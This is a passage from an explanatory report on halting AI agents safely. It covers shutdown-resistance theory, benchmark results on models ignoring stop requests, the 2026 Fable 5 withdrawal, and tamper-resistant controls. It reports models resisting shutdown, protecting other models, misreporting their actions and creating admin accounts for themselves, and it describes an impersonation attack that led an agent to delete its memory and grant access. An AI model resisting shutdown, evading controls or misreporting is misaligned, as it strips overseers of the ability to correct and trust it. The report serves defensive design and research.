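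The result depends heavily on how the builder designed the task. If the agent moved its records in transactions, killing it mid-batch might cost only $50 more than a clean stop, and the same $100 of expected harm would then favour an immediate stop. For the patient on the insulin pump, *S* includes the danger of leaving the pump unattended. That danger is very large if nobody is near and close to zero if a nurse is already at the bedside.

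Staff can estimate *r* for a familiar fault, such as a loop that corrupts records at a steady rate, but not for an agent that is behaving in a way nobody foresaw, which is when the estimate matters most. Such an agent's harm may also come from a single act instead of building up by the minute. If *L* is the loss from one such act before the checkpoint, the comparison becomes *p × L > S*. If *p* is 5%, an agent that could wire away more than $156,000 in those two minutes should stop immediately.

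A deceptive agent could also exploit the delay by taking its harmful step sooner, or by putting off reaching the checkpoint so that *t* keeps growing. It could also keep some delicate operation open at all times, so that *S* always looks too high for an immediate stop.

The usual safeguard is to block new external actions as soon as the wind-down begins. The orchestrator stops calling the model and refuses every tool call except those needed to finish or reverse the current step and save a record. If the harm were actually $100,000 a minute, waiting two minutes without a block would have an expected cost of $10,000, and an immediate stop would be better. If the block prevented 95% of the harm, the expected cost would fall to $500, and waiting would again be better. A fixed deadline covers the case where the agent never reaches its checkpoint. After two minutes, for example, the controlled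 stop becomes a category 0 stop whatever state the task is in.

Blocking new actions doesn't help if the step in progress is the harmful one. For example, a supposed migration may be copying supplier records to an intruder's server, and finishing the batch would complete the theft. If staff doubt the purpose of the run, and not just its quality, the orchestrator should reverse the current step if it can and interrupt it otherwise. Blocking new actions also relies on an uncompromised orchestrator, so an immediate stop is still necessary if an intruder controls it.

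### The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The largest halt of an AI service so far had no wind-down. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable 5, the public version, had strong safeguards, including classifiers (smaller AI systems) that blocked risky cybersecurity requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected organisations for defensive work.

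On 11 June Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told officials that its researchers had bypassed some of Fable's safeguards. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies also called officials. Officials spent hours the next morning trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. According to a source at the company, the government called Anthropic at 1 p.m. and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down.

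The formal order arrived at 5:21 p.m. and barred access by foreign nationals, including those inside the United States and those employed by Anthropic. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that everyone lost access because the order took effect immediately and the company could not check nationality in real time. Anthropic's other models stayed available.

The developer Willison (2026) was sending Fable 5 a short test message about once a minute that evening. The model answered at 9:57 p.m. Eastern time, but at 9:59 p.m. the reply was an error message recommending an older model, Opus 4.8. Any agent then running on Fable 5 would have met the same error on its next call, mid-task. Whether that did harm depended on the agent's orchestrator. One that could wind down without the model would have stopped cleanly, while one that switched automatically to Opus 4.8 would have carried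 on, perhaps with worse results. A reviewer at ServeTheHome lost a software development workflow that way because the older models were much less accurate at it.

The halt affected many more people than the order named. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warned that American companies could face interruptions even if their staff were entitled to use the models. It advised companies to find every internal tool that called the models and check what it did when one was unavailable. Cybersecurity leaders protested in an open letter, quoted in Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026), that the order had "taken the best models away from defenders".

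Officials maintained that the bypass unlocked dangerous cyber capabilities, according to Fortune (2026). They also blamed Anthropic's attitude. In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), one administration official said the company had known a bypass was possible and released the model anyway. A White House official said "our hands were tied". A person familiar with the government's thinking argued that the order would never have come if Anthropic had fixed the problem or paused access itself.

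Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the bypass had exposed only a few minor, known vulnerabilities, which other public models could also find. It argued that one narrow flaw did not justify recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people, and that the same standard would halt almost all new releases. It still accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a fair and transparent process set out in law.

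Anthropic's later tests support its account of the bypass. Amazon's researchers had obtained code that exploited one vulnerability, and every model Anthropic tested, including much weaker ones, could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result. Katie Moussouris, a security executive who had seen Amazon's report because Anthropic showed it to her, also thought the government's response was disproportionate to the report. Perez notes that the government disclosed no specific finding of its own, so outsiders can't estimate how much harm officials expected from leaving the models on.

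Even if the danger was as serious as officials believed, nationality was a poor basis for the halt. The bypass would work for an American criminal as well as for a foreign one, and most foreign users had no interest in it. A narrower halt would have blocked the type of request the bypass made possible and left the rest of the service running. Anthropic took that approach in the following weeks, when it trained a new classifier to recognise the technique. It is unclear whether officials would have accepted a temporary block on cybersecurity requests on 12 June, since they had asked for both models to be taken offline entirely.

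Access to the models returned in stages. *US government allows Anthropic limited release of AI model* (Gold, 2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June, while Fable 5 stayed blocked. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) puts the number of partners at more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, came back first, probably because the government could approve its users by name. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, though some of Anthropic's international partners were still waiting for Mythos 5.

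An overly broad halt can also have effects that outlast it. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, the US government ordered a six-month suspension of deepwater drilling. A court blocked this "blanket moratorium", criticising it for assuming that every rig was as dangerous as the one that had failed, but the government issued a second order to the same effect. Perez recounts that rigs left the Gulf of Mexico and two drilling companies later went bankrupt. The halt of Fable 5 was much shorter, but the service came back with a new classifier, which blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging.

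## Whether agents have reason to resist a stop, and whether they do

Suppose the finance manager halts the invoice agent after thirty of the day's sixty invoices. If the agent's only goal is to get as many invoices paid as possible, it will avoid the halt if it can. The same reasoning seems to apply to almost any task, so researchers have worried since at least 2008 that capable agents would resist shutdown.

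In this debate, an agent "wants" or "prefers" something if it acts as though it did. *The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) uses the words this way. None of the arguments requires an agent to be conscious or to fear death.

### Why almost any goal seems to favour staying on

The computer scientist Stuart Russell summarized the argument that agents have reason to resist shutdown as "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead" (quoted in Conitzer 2026, *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*). *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) breaks the argument into steps. For a wide range of goals and situations, an agent is more likely to reach its goal if it keeps running. Agents with those goals are therefore likely to try to preserve themselves, which includes avoiding shutdown.

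The premise usually holds, but not if someone else will finish the work. If the company starts a new run ten minutes after the halt, the suppliers still get paid.

Resisting a stop may help an agent reach its goal, but that alone doesn't make the agent likely to try. It also has to know that it can be stopped and be able to interfere. MuZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind, is Thornley's example of a system that lacks both the knowledge and the ability. Thorstad adds that an agent may have several goals. An invoice agent that also gives weight to the finance manager's wishes may do better by its own standards if it stops. The argument doesn't establish how much weight such wishes will have.

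Krakovna and Kramar tried to fill this gap with a mathematical model, which Thorstad describes. In the model, training determines what an agent values in situations it has met, but not in new ones. Any set of values that makes shutdown the best choice in some new situation can be changed by swapping the value of being off with the value of a state that the agent could keep returning to. The new set fits the training equally well, but a patient agent that has it will prefer to stay on. If there are nine such states, at least nine sets of values favour staying on for each one that favours shutdown.

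That makes resistance likely only if training is equally likely to produce any of these sets. Thorstad rejects this assumption because models apply what they learn to new cases. For example, a model that has learned not to steal a garden snake will probably also leave an albino snake alone. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) objects similarly to an earlier result by Turner and colleagues. We can't infer much about how a particular agent will behave from what most possible values would favour.

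Thorstad argues mainly against the claim that agents would resist shutdown even when they were about to cause an existential catastrophe. Thorstad doesn't expect critics to dispute a more modest claim, that some future systems will resist in some situations unless developers intervene. If the modest claim is true, that is enough to cause a problem for a company with a kill switch.

### The off-switch game

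*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyzes when an agent does better to leave its off switch alone. The agent moves first. It can act at once and bypass the human, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait while the human decides whether to switch it off. It aims only to do what is best for the human, but it isn't certain what that is.

Suppose the invoice agent is considering a batch of payments. It puts a 90% chance on the batch being right, which would be worth +10 to the company, and a 10% chance on its being a mistake, worth −20. Switching off is worth 0. If the agent acts at once, the expected value is

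*0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−20) = 7*.

A faultless finance manager would allow the good batch and stop the bad one, so waiting is worth

*0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9*.

The difference of 2 is the expected loss that the manager prevents. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that an agent of this kind never loses by deferring to a fully rational human, and that it strictly gains if it thinks the action could turn out either good or bad.

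Now let the manager make the wrong decision at rate *e*, whether the batch is good or bad. Waiting is then worth

*0.9 × 10 × (1 − e) + 0.1 × (−20) × e = 9 − 11e*,

which is more than 7 only if *e* is below 2/11, or about 18%. Above that rate, the agent serves the company better by acting unasked.

Needless stops account for most of this effect. If the manager's only mistake were to let bad batches through, waiting would be worth *9 − 2e*, which never falls below 7. If the only mistake were to stop good batches, waiting would be worth *9 − 9e*, which falls below 7 once *e* passes 22%. An operator who halts too many good runs therefore gives such an agent a reason to bypass the switch, while one who only misses faults doesn't.

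Confidence has a similar effect. If the agent is 99% sure of the batch, acting is worth 9.7 and waiting is worth *9.9 − 10.1e*, so a human error rate of 2% is enough to make acting the better choice. An agent that is completely sure gains nothing by waiting. Sometimes it is right not to defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the child an off switch. But an agent can also be sure and wrong, and then it would bypass the human when the human was needed.

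*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the game to other patterns of human error. The agent's choice still depends on how confident it is in its own judgement and in the human's.

The result also depends on the agent's aim. An agent that only maximises the number of paid invoices gets no useful information from the manager's decision, and the switch is only an obstacle to it.

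### What agents learn from interruptions

An agent can also learn to avoid being stopped during training, without reasoning about off switches. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. Half the time it rains, and a person shuts the robot down outside and brings it in, so it earns nothing. Carrying therefore earns 0.5 on average, less than sorting, and the robot learns to stay indoors even though its operators wanted it to go outside.

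Orseau and Armstrong call an agent safely interruptible if it still learns to act as though nobody would ever interrupt it again. They proved that Q-learning, a standard training algorithm, has this property. Q-learning values an action on the assumption that the agent will make the best available choice afterwards, so a forced stop doesn't lower the value. Sarsa, a similar algorithm, uses whatever action comes next, including a forced one, and so learns to avoid interruptions. Having Sarsa use the action the agent would have chosen itself fixes this.

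The proofs have conditions that would be awkward in practice. The agent must keep exploring every situation, so an interruption can't always take effect when someone presses the button, although the chance that it does rises towards certainty over time. That may be acceptable in a simulator, but not in a working kill switch. Orseau and Armstrong also left open whether the result extends to policy-search methods, which include the reinforcement learning commonly used on language models. Developers can't simply delete the halted runs from the training data either, because this is likely to introduce its own bias.

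Safe interruptibility also covers only what an agent learns from past interruptions. A language model can read about its kill switch in a company document and work out the consequences before anyone has used the switch.

### Thornley's theorems

Thornley asks more generally what preferences would lead an agent to leave a shutdown button alone. The agent can leave the button, try to prevent anyone from pressing it, or try to cause someone to press it. Suppose the chance of a press is 50%, 10% and 90% respectively, and the invoice agent expects to pay twenty more invoices if nobody presses the button and none if somebody does. It can then expect to pay 10 invoices if it leaves the button alone, 18 if it tries to prevent a press, and 2 if it tries to cause one. By Thornley's first theorem, an agent that prefers staying on will reliably try to prevent the press, and one that prefers shutting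 down will reliably try to cause it.

The theorem has six conditions. Most are ordinary requirements of sensible choice, such as thinking at least one step ahead and not having circular preferences. The contentious one is that the agent doesn't care whether it has tampered with the button, only what happens as a result.

The theorem would not apply to an agent with no preference about the button, but the second theorem shows how hard such an agent is to design. Thornley imagines an agent that discovers between zero and five facts in either a short run or a long one, so there are 36 ways to pair a short run with a long one. The agent prefers more facts to fewer in runs of equal length, and it can rank any two outcomes, with ties allowed. If a short run tied with two different long runs, those two would have to tie with each other, yet the agent prefers the one with more facts. Each short run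 can therefore tie with at most one long run. This leaves the agent with a preference in at least 30 of the 36 pairs, and each preference gives it a reason to press the button or prevent it from being pressed.

The third theorem suggests that the time and effort of interfering with a shutdown often won't deter an agent. Suppose the agent would rather discover 101 facts in the next period than 50 in this one, as a reasonably patient agent should. It will then give up the 50 facts to prevent a shutdown that would keep it from discovering the 101. More patient agents will sacrifice more, and patience is part of what makes an agent useful.

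Thornley thinks training agents to dislike tampering can be only part of a solution. The agent may learn to avoid only the methods its trainers thought of, or its aversion may be too weak when more is at stake than in training. Nobody yet understands these systems well enough to check for either problem.

Thorstad objects that the theorems leave out the request to stop. A dog may drop something disgusting when told to, even if it would like to eat it. A request to shut down is evidence that carrying on may do harm, and an agent that cares about people's wishes will also care about defying the request. This argument is persuasive for urgent warnings but weaker for routine halts, since reaching a three-hour limit provides no new evidence about whether an agent's invoices are correct. It also assumes that developers can train agents to care enough about people's wishes, which Thornley doubts.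 Their disagreement is mostly about training, which mathematics can't settle.

### Three ways to remove the incentive

One proposal drops the assumption that an agent can rank any two outcomes. Thorstad describes work by Cullen and colleagues, who trained simple agents in grid mazes to have preferences only between runs of the same length, so that they have nothing to gain from a longer run. The agents collected nearly as many coins as possible for each length, but chose the length more or less at random. Thorstad objects that such agents pass up coins they could collect. In a maze where pressing a button gives the agent three more steps and an extra coin, an ordinary agent presses it, but the trained agent does so only about half the time. When the trained agent does press the button, it still delays its own shutdown.

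*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) proposes giving a shutdown instruction priority over everything else. If obeying were worth 1,000 points, a task worth 1,001 would outweigh it, so the agent instead compares its options on obedience first and uses the task only to break ties. It would then stop with no invoices paid, even if carrying on would let it pay a million. The priority applies only once someone has given the instruction, so the agent has no reason to seek shutdown at other times.

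Benavoli and colleagues acknowledge that an agent would find this rule hard to learn from examples of human preferences. Choosing the rule's scope is also difficult. If the priority covers future instructions, the agent might abandon all useful work to make itself a millionth less likely to miss one. If it covers only instructions already received, the agent can still try to prevent people from giving new ones.

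One version of the off-switch game models people with limited reasoning ability. In that version, an agent stays under supervision only if it keeps track of how unsure it is about what the person wants, rather than relying on a single best guess. The usual way of training language models makes this harder, because people must pick the better of two answers even when they can't compare them. Their choices may then change from day to day and look like errors, and in the game an agent has less reason to defer to someone who seems to make errors.

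In Conitzer's design, shutdown is the agent's main goal. The agent works inside a weak sandbox, which sits inside a stronger one, and the off button is between the two. While the agent can't reach the button, it pursues a secondary goal, such as paying invoices. If it is capable enough to escape the inner sandbox, it presses the button and shuts down.

Conitzer gives an informal proof that nobody would ever create a dangerous AI this way, but it needs strong assumptions. Escaping the inner sandbox must take less ability than being dangerous does. Developers must first test a system that is able to escape but not yet dangerous, that system must press the button immediately, and the developers must then stop building stronger ones. The last assumption is doubtful, because developers could strengthen the sandbox and carry on. Conitzer also worries that an agent might escape only after people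 had come to depend on it. And an agent that wants to shut down but can't reach the button has a reason to provoke its operator into stopping it, which is the other half of Thornley's first theorem.

These proposals remain largely untested on the language models that companies actually use. Perez sees real progress on resistance but no robust solution yet.

### What recent models do

The theorems describe agents that pursue goals consistently, which language models may not do, so tests matter more than proofs here. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) inserted a request to stop into recordings of 150 coding tasks and sessions. They tested seven models on every recording, with each of six wordings at ten positions, for a total of 63,000 tests. A model could stop, postpone, refuse, or ask for a check of the request's digital signature, which would show whether the authorised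 operator had sent it.

The models nearly always stopped. They failed to comply in 0.8% of tests on SWE-bench Verified (software faults), 3.6% on Terminal-Bench 2 (command-line tasks) and 1.4% on sessions recorded from real developers. GPT-5.6-Sol and Claude Fable 5 stayed at or below 0.3% on all three.

In further runs, Biyani and colleagues removed the signature check, so the request arrived as plain text. They also planted fake requests in files the models read, where the right response was to ignore them. The table shows the results on Terminal-Bench 2.

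| Model | Failed to stop, with signature check | Failed to stop, without it | Obeyed a planted request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

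Some of what looks like resistance is probably caution. Fable 5 ignored almost a quarter of the plain-text requests, but it also ignored all the fakes except one, while Gemini obeyed nearly everything. But caution doesn't explain every failure, because 61% of the failures in the developer sessions came after the check had confirmed that the request was genuine.

The models' stated reasons are mixed. In about a quarter of the failures in developer sessions, the model put the task first. In another 18.5%, it agreed to stop but selected the option to postpone, which looks more like confusion. On SWE-bench, the model gave no reason in half of the failures. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) cautions that a model's choice to keep running in a test does not show that it has a self-preservation motive. The motive makes little difference to the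 operator, because the payments go out either way.

The wording of the stop order made a large difference. On Terminal-Bench, without the signature check, an order to stop because the run had used 95% of its token budget failed in 31.1% of tests, compared with 3.1% for an order attributed to a human overseer. Kimi K3 responded to one budget message with "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget", so showing agents their remaining budget will probably make some of them hurry.

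Models resisted much more in other experiments. Schlatter and colleagues (2026), whose results Thorstad summarises, gave thirteen models a task that a shutdown would interrupt. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted in 88% to 95% of runs. In a test with fictional emails, Claude 4 tried to get its planned shutdown cancelled. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) reports that researchers at two University of California campuses found models acting to keep other models from being turned off.

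Wording also mattered in the study by Schlatter and colleagues. When the user's message told models to allow the shutdown, the rate of resistance fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 that this instruction took priority over all others lowered its rate to 2%. Benavoli and colleagues note that, oddly, most models in the same study resisted more when the instruction was in the system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions and normally outranks a user's message.

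Researchers at DeepMind later eliminated the resistance in three models by explaining how to comply. Telling the models that a more capable system would replace them also worked, which would be expected if they were mainly trying to get the task done. Thorstad concludes that unclear requests caused much of the original result. That is plausible, but an operator in an emergency can't try several wordings.

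These scenarios are also artificial, and a model that suspects a test may behave better than it would in real use. Biyani and colleagues had two other models estimate how likely each transcript was to come from a test. The average was 0.95 or higher for the benchmark tasks and 0.79 for the developer sessions, close to the 0.81 for transcripts of real use. The failure rate in the developer sessions fell between the rates on the two benchmarks, so there is no clear sign that suspicion kept the rates low. But the models that made the estimates were not the ones being tested, and the two benchmarks and the developer sessions had different scoring rules.

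The tests behind these low rates had other limits. Biyani and colleagues tested only whether a model complies with a stop request it receives, so a model that talked its operator out of ever sending one would get a perfect score. All the goals came from the instructions, so the tests didn't cover goals a model might have picked up in training. The researchers also counted a reply that agreed to stop as stopping, although no process had to end.

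### Why the stop has to be external

Even a small failure rate matters when there are many agents. The July 2026 incident involved about 1,200 agents. If each ignored a typed request to stop 3.6% of the time, about 43 would keep running, and at 0.3% about four would. Agents that share a model and similar instructions may also fail together, so the number that keep running could be zero on one day and hundreds on another.

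An instruction to accept shutdown is still worth including, because it takes almost no effort and an agent that cooperates can save a record of its work. But the orchestrator should block new actions without waiting for the agent's reply, and it shouldn't treat "I have stopped" as proof. It also shouldn't rely on an agent to announce a refusal. In 77% of the failures in runs without a signature check, the model carried on with the task without refusing or asking for a delay, so staff need to watch the tool calls.

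If models sometimes protect one another, ordinary software or a person, and not only a supervising agent, should be able to halt the agents it manages. For example, once the bank rejects the invoice agent's credential, no more payments go out, even if the model treats the stop request as a forgery or keeps working to finish the batch.

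## Protecting the stop against tampering and false commands

A stop is tamper-resistant if nobody without authority can block or trigger it. Revoking the invoice agent's bank credential stops its payments only if the agent can't get another one. If a stranger can revoke the credential, they can leave the company's suppliers unpaid at any time.

Ignoring an order is only one way to block a stop. Raising a run's budget to a billion dollars blocks the budget stop, and deleting the records that would have alerted the finance manager can block the kill switch. The authority to stop a system can be given to many people or only a few. As Perez notes, anyone near an escalator may press its stop button, although a needless stop can injure riders. A company would normally let only a few named people halt an agent that moves money.

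Meeting one condition makes the other harder to meet. Suppose three managers each hold a key to the kill switch. At any moment, each manager has a 20% chance of being out of reach, and there is a 1% chance that an intruder has stolen any one key. If these events are independent, the risks depend on how many keys a stop requires.

| Keys required | Chance that managers can't stop the agent | Chance that an intruder can |
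|---|---|---|
| Any one | 0.8% | 3% |
| Any two | 10.4% | 0.03% |
| All three | 48.8% | 0.0001% |

One key should be enough to stop the invoice agent, because a forged stop delays some payments, while a missed stop could cost $40,000. Restarting the agent or raising its limits can wait until a second person approves.

### Who might tamper

An agent may interfere with the stop to finish its task, as some models have done in tests. An outsider may also hijack the agent through prompt injection. Podala Narasimha assumes the worst case, in which the hijacker fully controls which tools the agent calls and with what arguments. Defences that hold under this assumption also hold against an agent that resists on its own, so the builder doesn't have to work out which is happening.

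Insiders already have legitimate access. A clerk might use the agent to make an unauthorized payment, and an administrator might raise a limit to hide a fraud. An intruder may attack the stop itself instead of the agent, to disable it or set it off.

These groups can overlap. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents created administrator accounts for themselves, which gave them an insider's powers. A system that trusts every administrator account would have trusted the agents.

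### Keeping the controls out of the agent's reach

The software that enforces the limits should run as a separate process under a separate account, and the agent's account should have no permission to change that software. NVIDIA's *OpenShell*, an open-source program for running agents, puts each agent in a sandbox, and a supervisor outside the sandbox checks the agent's outgoing requests. The sandbox's restrictions still apply when the agent runs code it has written or starts other programs.

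The value of this separation depends on what the two sides still share. Podala Narasimha points out that ordinary containers on one machine share its kernel, the core of the operating system, so a single flaw there can let a program escape its container. Giving each agent a lightweight virtual machine with its own kernel isolates it more strongly, and a separate physical machine isolates it further, but each step costs more to run.

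The agent should also have no tool that can change its limits. Removing the "change budget" tool isn't enough if the agent can run commands, because a command can edit any file the agent's account can write to, so the account's permissions matter more than the list of tools. Podala Narasimha's sample policy for Kubernetes, a system that runs programs across many servers, bars agents from changing anything in the area where they run or in the areas that control the cluster. The Kubernetes server enforces the policy, so the policy still applies if an agent uses a stolen token from one of the agents' accounts to bypass the gateway.

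With these restrictions, an agent that maintains servers can't repair the ones that enforce its own limits, and an agent that needs a larger budget has to ask for it. Salesforce connected OpenShell to Slack so that staff can approve or reject agents' requests for more permissions, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Launches Open Platform to Secure Autonomous AI Agents*. If requests arrive every few minutes, staff may start approving them without reading them.

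A gateway can also hold the agent's credentials. In OpenShell, the supervisor adds the real credential to a request only after the request passes its checks. A hijacked invoice agent would have no bank password to leak or copy to another machine, and staff could cut off its access at the supervisor without waiting for the bank. But the supervisor holds the credentials of every agent it serves, which makes it a valuable target, and those agents can't work while it is down. It also has to parse each kind of traffic well enough to distinguish a harmless read from a payment.

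### Leases and fail-closed defaults

All of these controls depend on the stop order arriving. A lease removes that dependence because it expires unless something renews it. Suppose the gateway accepts the invoice agent's calls only while its run has a valid lease. Every 20 seconds, a renewal service resets the lease to 60 seconds, unless somebody has marked the run as stopped. If the finance manager marks the run as stopped but the message to the gateway gets lost, the agent can keep making calls for at most 60 seconds.

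Cutting the connection between the renewal service and the gateway therefore no longer prevents a stop. But if the manager's order never reaches the renewal service, the renewals continue. The kill switch should be part of that service, with a second route to the gateway in case the manager can't reach the service.

The drawback of a short lease is that any outage of the renewal service longer than 60 seconds halts every healthy run. The first runs halt after about 40 seconds, because their leases were already 20 seconds old when the outage began.

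Suppose the company always has 200 runs going and each needless halt costs $40, so an outage that halts them all costs $8,000. In a typical year the renewal service has fifteen outages of about 30 seconds, four of five minutes and one of two hours. Once a year a stop order gets lost, and the agent does $1,000 of damage a minute until its lease expires or it reaches its $40,000 transfer budget.

| Lease | Outages that halt every run | Cost of those halts | Damage after the lost order | Total per year |
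|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 seconds | 5 | $40,000 | $1,000 | $41,000 |
| 10 minutes | 1 | $8,000 | $10,000 | $18,000 |
| 3 hours | 0 | $0 | $40,000 | $40,000 |

The ten-minute lease is the cheapest of these three, but making the renewal service more reliable would be better. If a backup server kept every outage under 40 seconds, the 60-second lease would cost only $1,000 a year. The backup would also have to receive every stop order, or it would keep renewing leases that the main server had ended.

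Leases also make unauthorized halts easier, since anyone who can take down the renewal service can stop all 200 runs. The service therefore needs protection against overload as well as intruders. An expired lease should normally start a controlled wind-down, because an outage is not evidence that any particular agent has misbehaved.

A lease is fail-closed, meaning that a fault in the mechanism blocks action. Designers must choose whether to fail closed wherever one program checks another. If the budget ledger doesn't respond, the orchestrator can refuse the next call or let it through, and letting it through would help an intruder get round the budget. Podala Narasimha's sample policy rejects an agent's request when the check fails. It applies only to the agents' accounts, so staff can still log in and repair the fault. Where stopping is itself dangerous, as with the insulin pump, a fault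 should switch control to a safe backup.

### Logs and two-person control

An intruder can prevent staff from stopping an agent by falsifying the records, because staff who don't know what the agent is doing have no reason to stop it. NVIDIA (2026) notes that some of the agents that recently broke out of test environments misreported what they had done. The gateway should therefore write the log, using an account that the agent can't use.

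A tamper-evident log reveals later changes. Each entry includes a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the entire previous entry. If someone alters Monday's record of a payment, its fingerprint no longer matches the one stored in the next entry. An administrator could recalculate every later fingerprint to hide the change, so the gateway should send the latest one to a separate system every minute or so. Checking the log against that copy would then reveal any change to the earlier entries. The log can't show that an entry was true when the gateway wrote it, and it makes lawful deletion awkward if the entries contain personal data.

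Two-person control prevents a single insider from raising the limits alone. One administrator proposes a higher budget, and a second has to approve it. Lowering a limit should need only one person, because requiring two would slow down a response to trouble. Requiring a second approval can delay legitimate work. If the year-end invoices use up the budget at 11 p.m., the agent has to wait until a second administrator is available. The system should also confirm that a person is using each administrator's account, for example by requiring a touch on a physical security key, since an agent may have gained access to one of the accounts.

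### Stop orders from strangers

An agent that accepts stop orders in conversation has to determine who is giving them. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira and colleagues (2026) tested this with an agent on the chat platform Discord. A researcher who did not own the agent changed their display name to match the owner's. In the channel where the researcher and the agent had already been talking, the agent detected that the account's permanent user ID did not match the owner's and refused to cooperate.

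The researcher then opened a new private channel under the same name. There the agent could not access the earlier conversation or its own earlier suspicions, and it judged ownership mainly by the display name and the tone of the messages. It accepted an order to shut the system down, deleted the files that held its memory and settings, and gave the researcher administrative access. Shapira and colleagues report that the agent complied with the shutdown order, but their screenshot shows it only preparing to shut down.

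In another test, a researcher persuaded the agent to help write a "constitution" and to keep a link to it in memory. The researcher could still edit the document and later added a "holiday" on which the agent was supposed to get other agents to shut down, which it tried to do. A false stop order can therefore reach agents through another agent they trust, so an agent should be able to halt others only if its job requires it.

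A third researcher, who was a stranger to the agent, persuaded it to stop without using a disguise. The agent had published the researcher's name without permission, and the researcher used this to demand larger and larger concessions until the agent agreed to leave the server. It then announced more than a dozen times that it was done responding, but it still replied whenever someone new addressed it because it had no way to ignore messages or halt itself.

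Shapira and colleagues suggest putting the owner's permanent user ID in the agent's instructions. This would help on Discord but not on platforms without a stable ID, and the model would still decide whether to accept a stop order. A stronger design sends the order to the orchestrator or the gateway, where ordinary software checks a digital signature before the model sees anything. The signed order should name the run and include a single-use number so that nobody can reuse an old order. It should authorise only the stop, because the worst damage in the display-name test came from deleting files and transferring control, which a halt doesn't require.

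Authentication can prevent an authorized person from stopping an agent in an emergency. A manager who has lost the signing key can't prove their authority, and the incident that made the stop necessary may also have taken down the login service. The company needs a fallback that doesn't depend on the key or the login service, such as a switch in a locked room or a telephone procedure agreed with the bank.

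Signatures don't protect automatic trips, because events trigger them rather than commands. A flood of invoices with new bank details could trip the invoice agent's breaker, deliberately or by accident. This is another reason the breaker should block only transfers to new accounts.

### Triton, an attack on a safety system

In 2017 intruders attacked the emergency shutdown system at a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. Their malware, known as Triton, was built for the plant's Triconex safety controllers, made by Schneider Electric. These controllers run the automatic shutdown separately from the ordinary control system.

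The intruders reached a workstation that engineers used to program the controllers and tried to install their own code. That code could have let them disable the automatic shutdown or trigger one whenever they chose. But some of the controllers failed an internal consistency check and, because they were designed to fail closed, went into their safe state and shut down the process. The owner investigated the shutdown and found the malware.

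Triconex controllers have a physical key switch that can block changes to their program. During the Triton attack, the switch was in the programming position. The equivalent for agents would be a store of limits that accepts changes only for a few minutes after somebody unlocks it, then relocks automatically because people forget to lock it themselves.

The attack also shows that a separate safety system needs its own protection. Moving the limits to another server keeps the agents from tampering with them, but an intruder can attack that server directly.

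### Off-switches built into chips

Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes leases under which the chips that run AI models would stop unless they kept receiving permission. Nobody can reliably send a shutdown command to stolen or smuggled chips, because they may be shielded, offline and in an unknown place.

Each chip would contain thousands of small circuits called security blocks, each controlling a simple but essential operation, such as addition or data routing. A block generates a random number, which the chip's owner sends to whoever authorises use. The authoriser signs a licence for that number with a private key. The block checks the signature against a public key built into its wiring and, if the signature is valid, increases a stored allowance. Each operation uses one unit of the allowance, and the block stops working when none is left. The allowance starts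 at zero whenever the chip powers on.

Because each block checks independently, an attacker would have to defeat most of them without damaging the chip. Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use about 0.5% of the 80 billion transistors in an NVIDIA H100. The chip stores no secret that an attacker could extract. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, contrasts this design with one that puts enforcement in an extra processor inside a tamper-proof enclosure, where only that processor has to be guarded.

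Petrie mainly aims to stop a well-funded private group from secretly unlocking 10,000 or more chips. A more ambitious goal is to defend the chips against a state that has physical access to them. Petrie also requires that nobody be able to use the blocks to disable legitimate chips or extract data, so the design has to meet both conditions of tamper resistance.

The authorising keys are harder to protect than the chips. A thief who obtained the keys could license any chip, and someone who destroyed every copy of them would permanently disable all the chips. Petrie recommends keeping backups in several places, using different keys for different batches of chips, and requiring several independent parties to cooperate to sign. Backups protect against destruction but give thieves more copies to target, which is one reason to require more than one party to sign.

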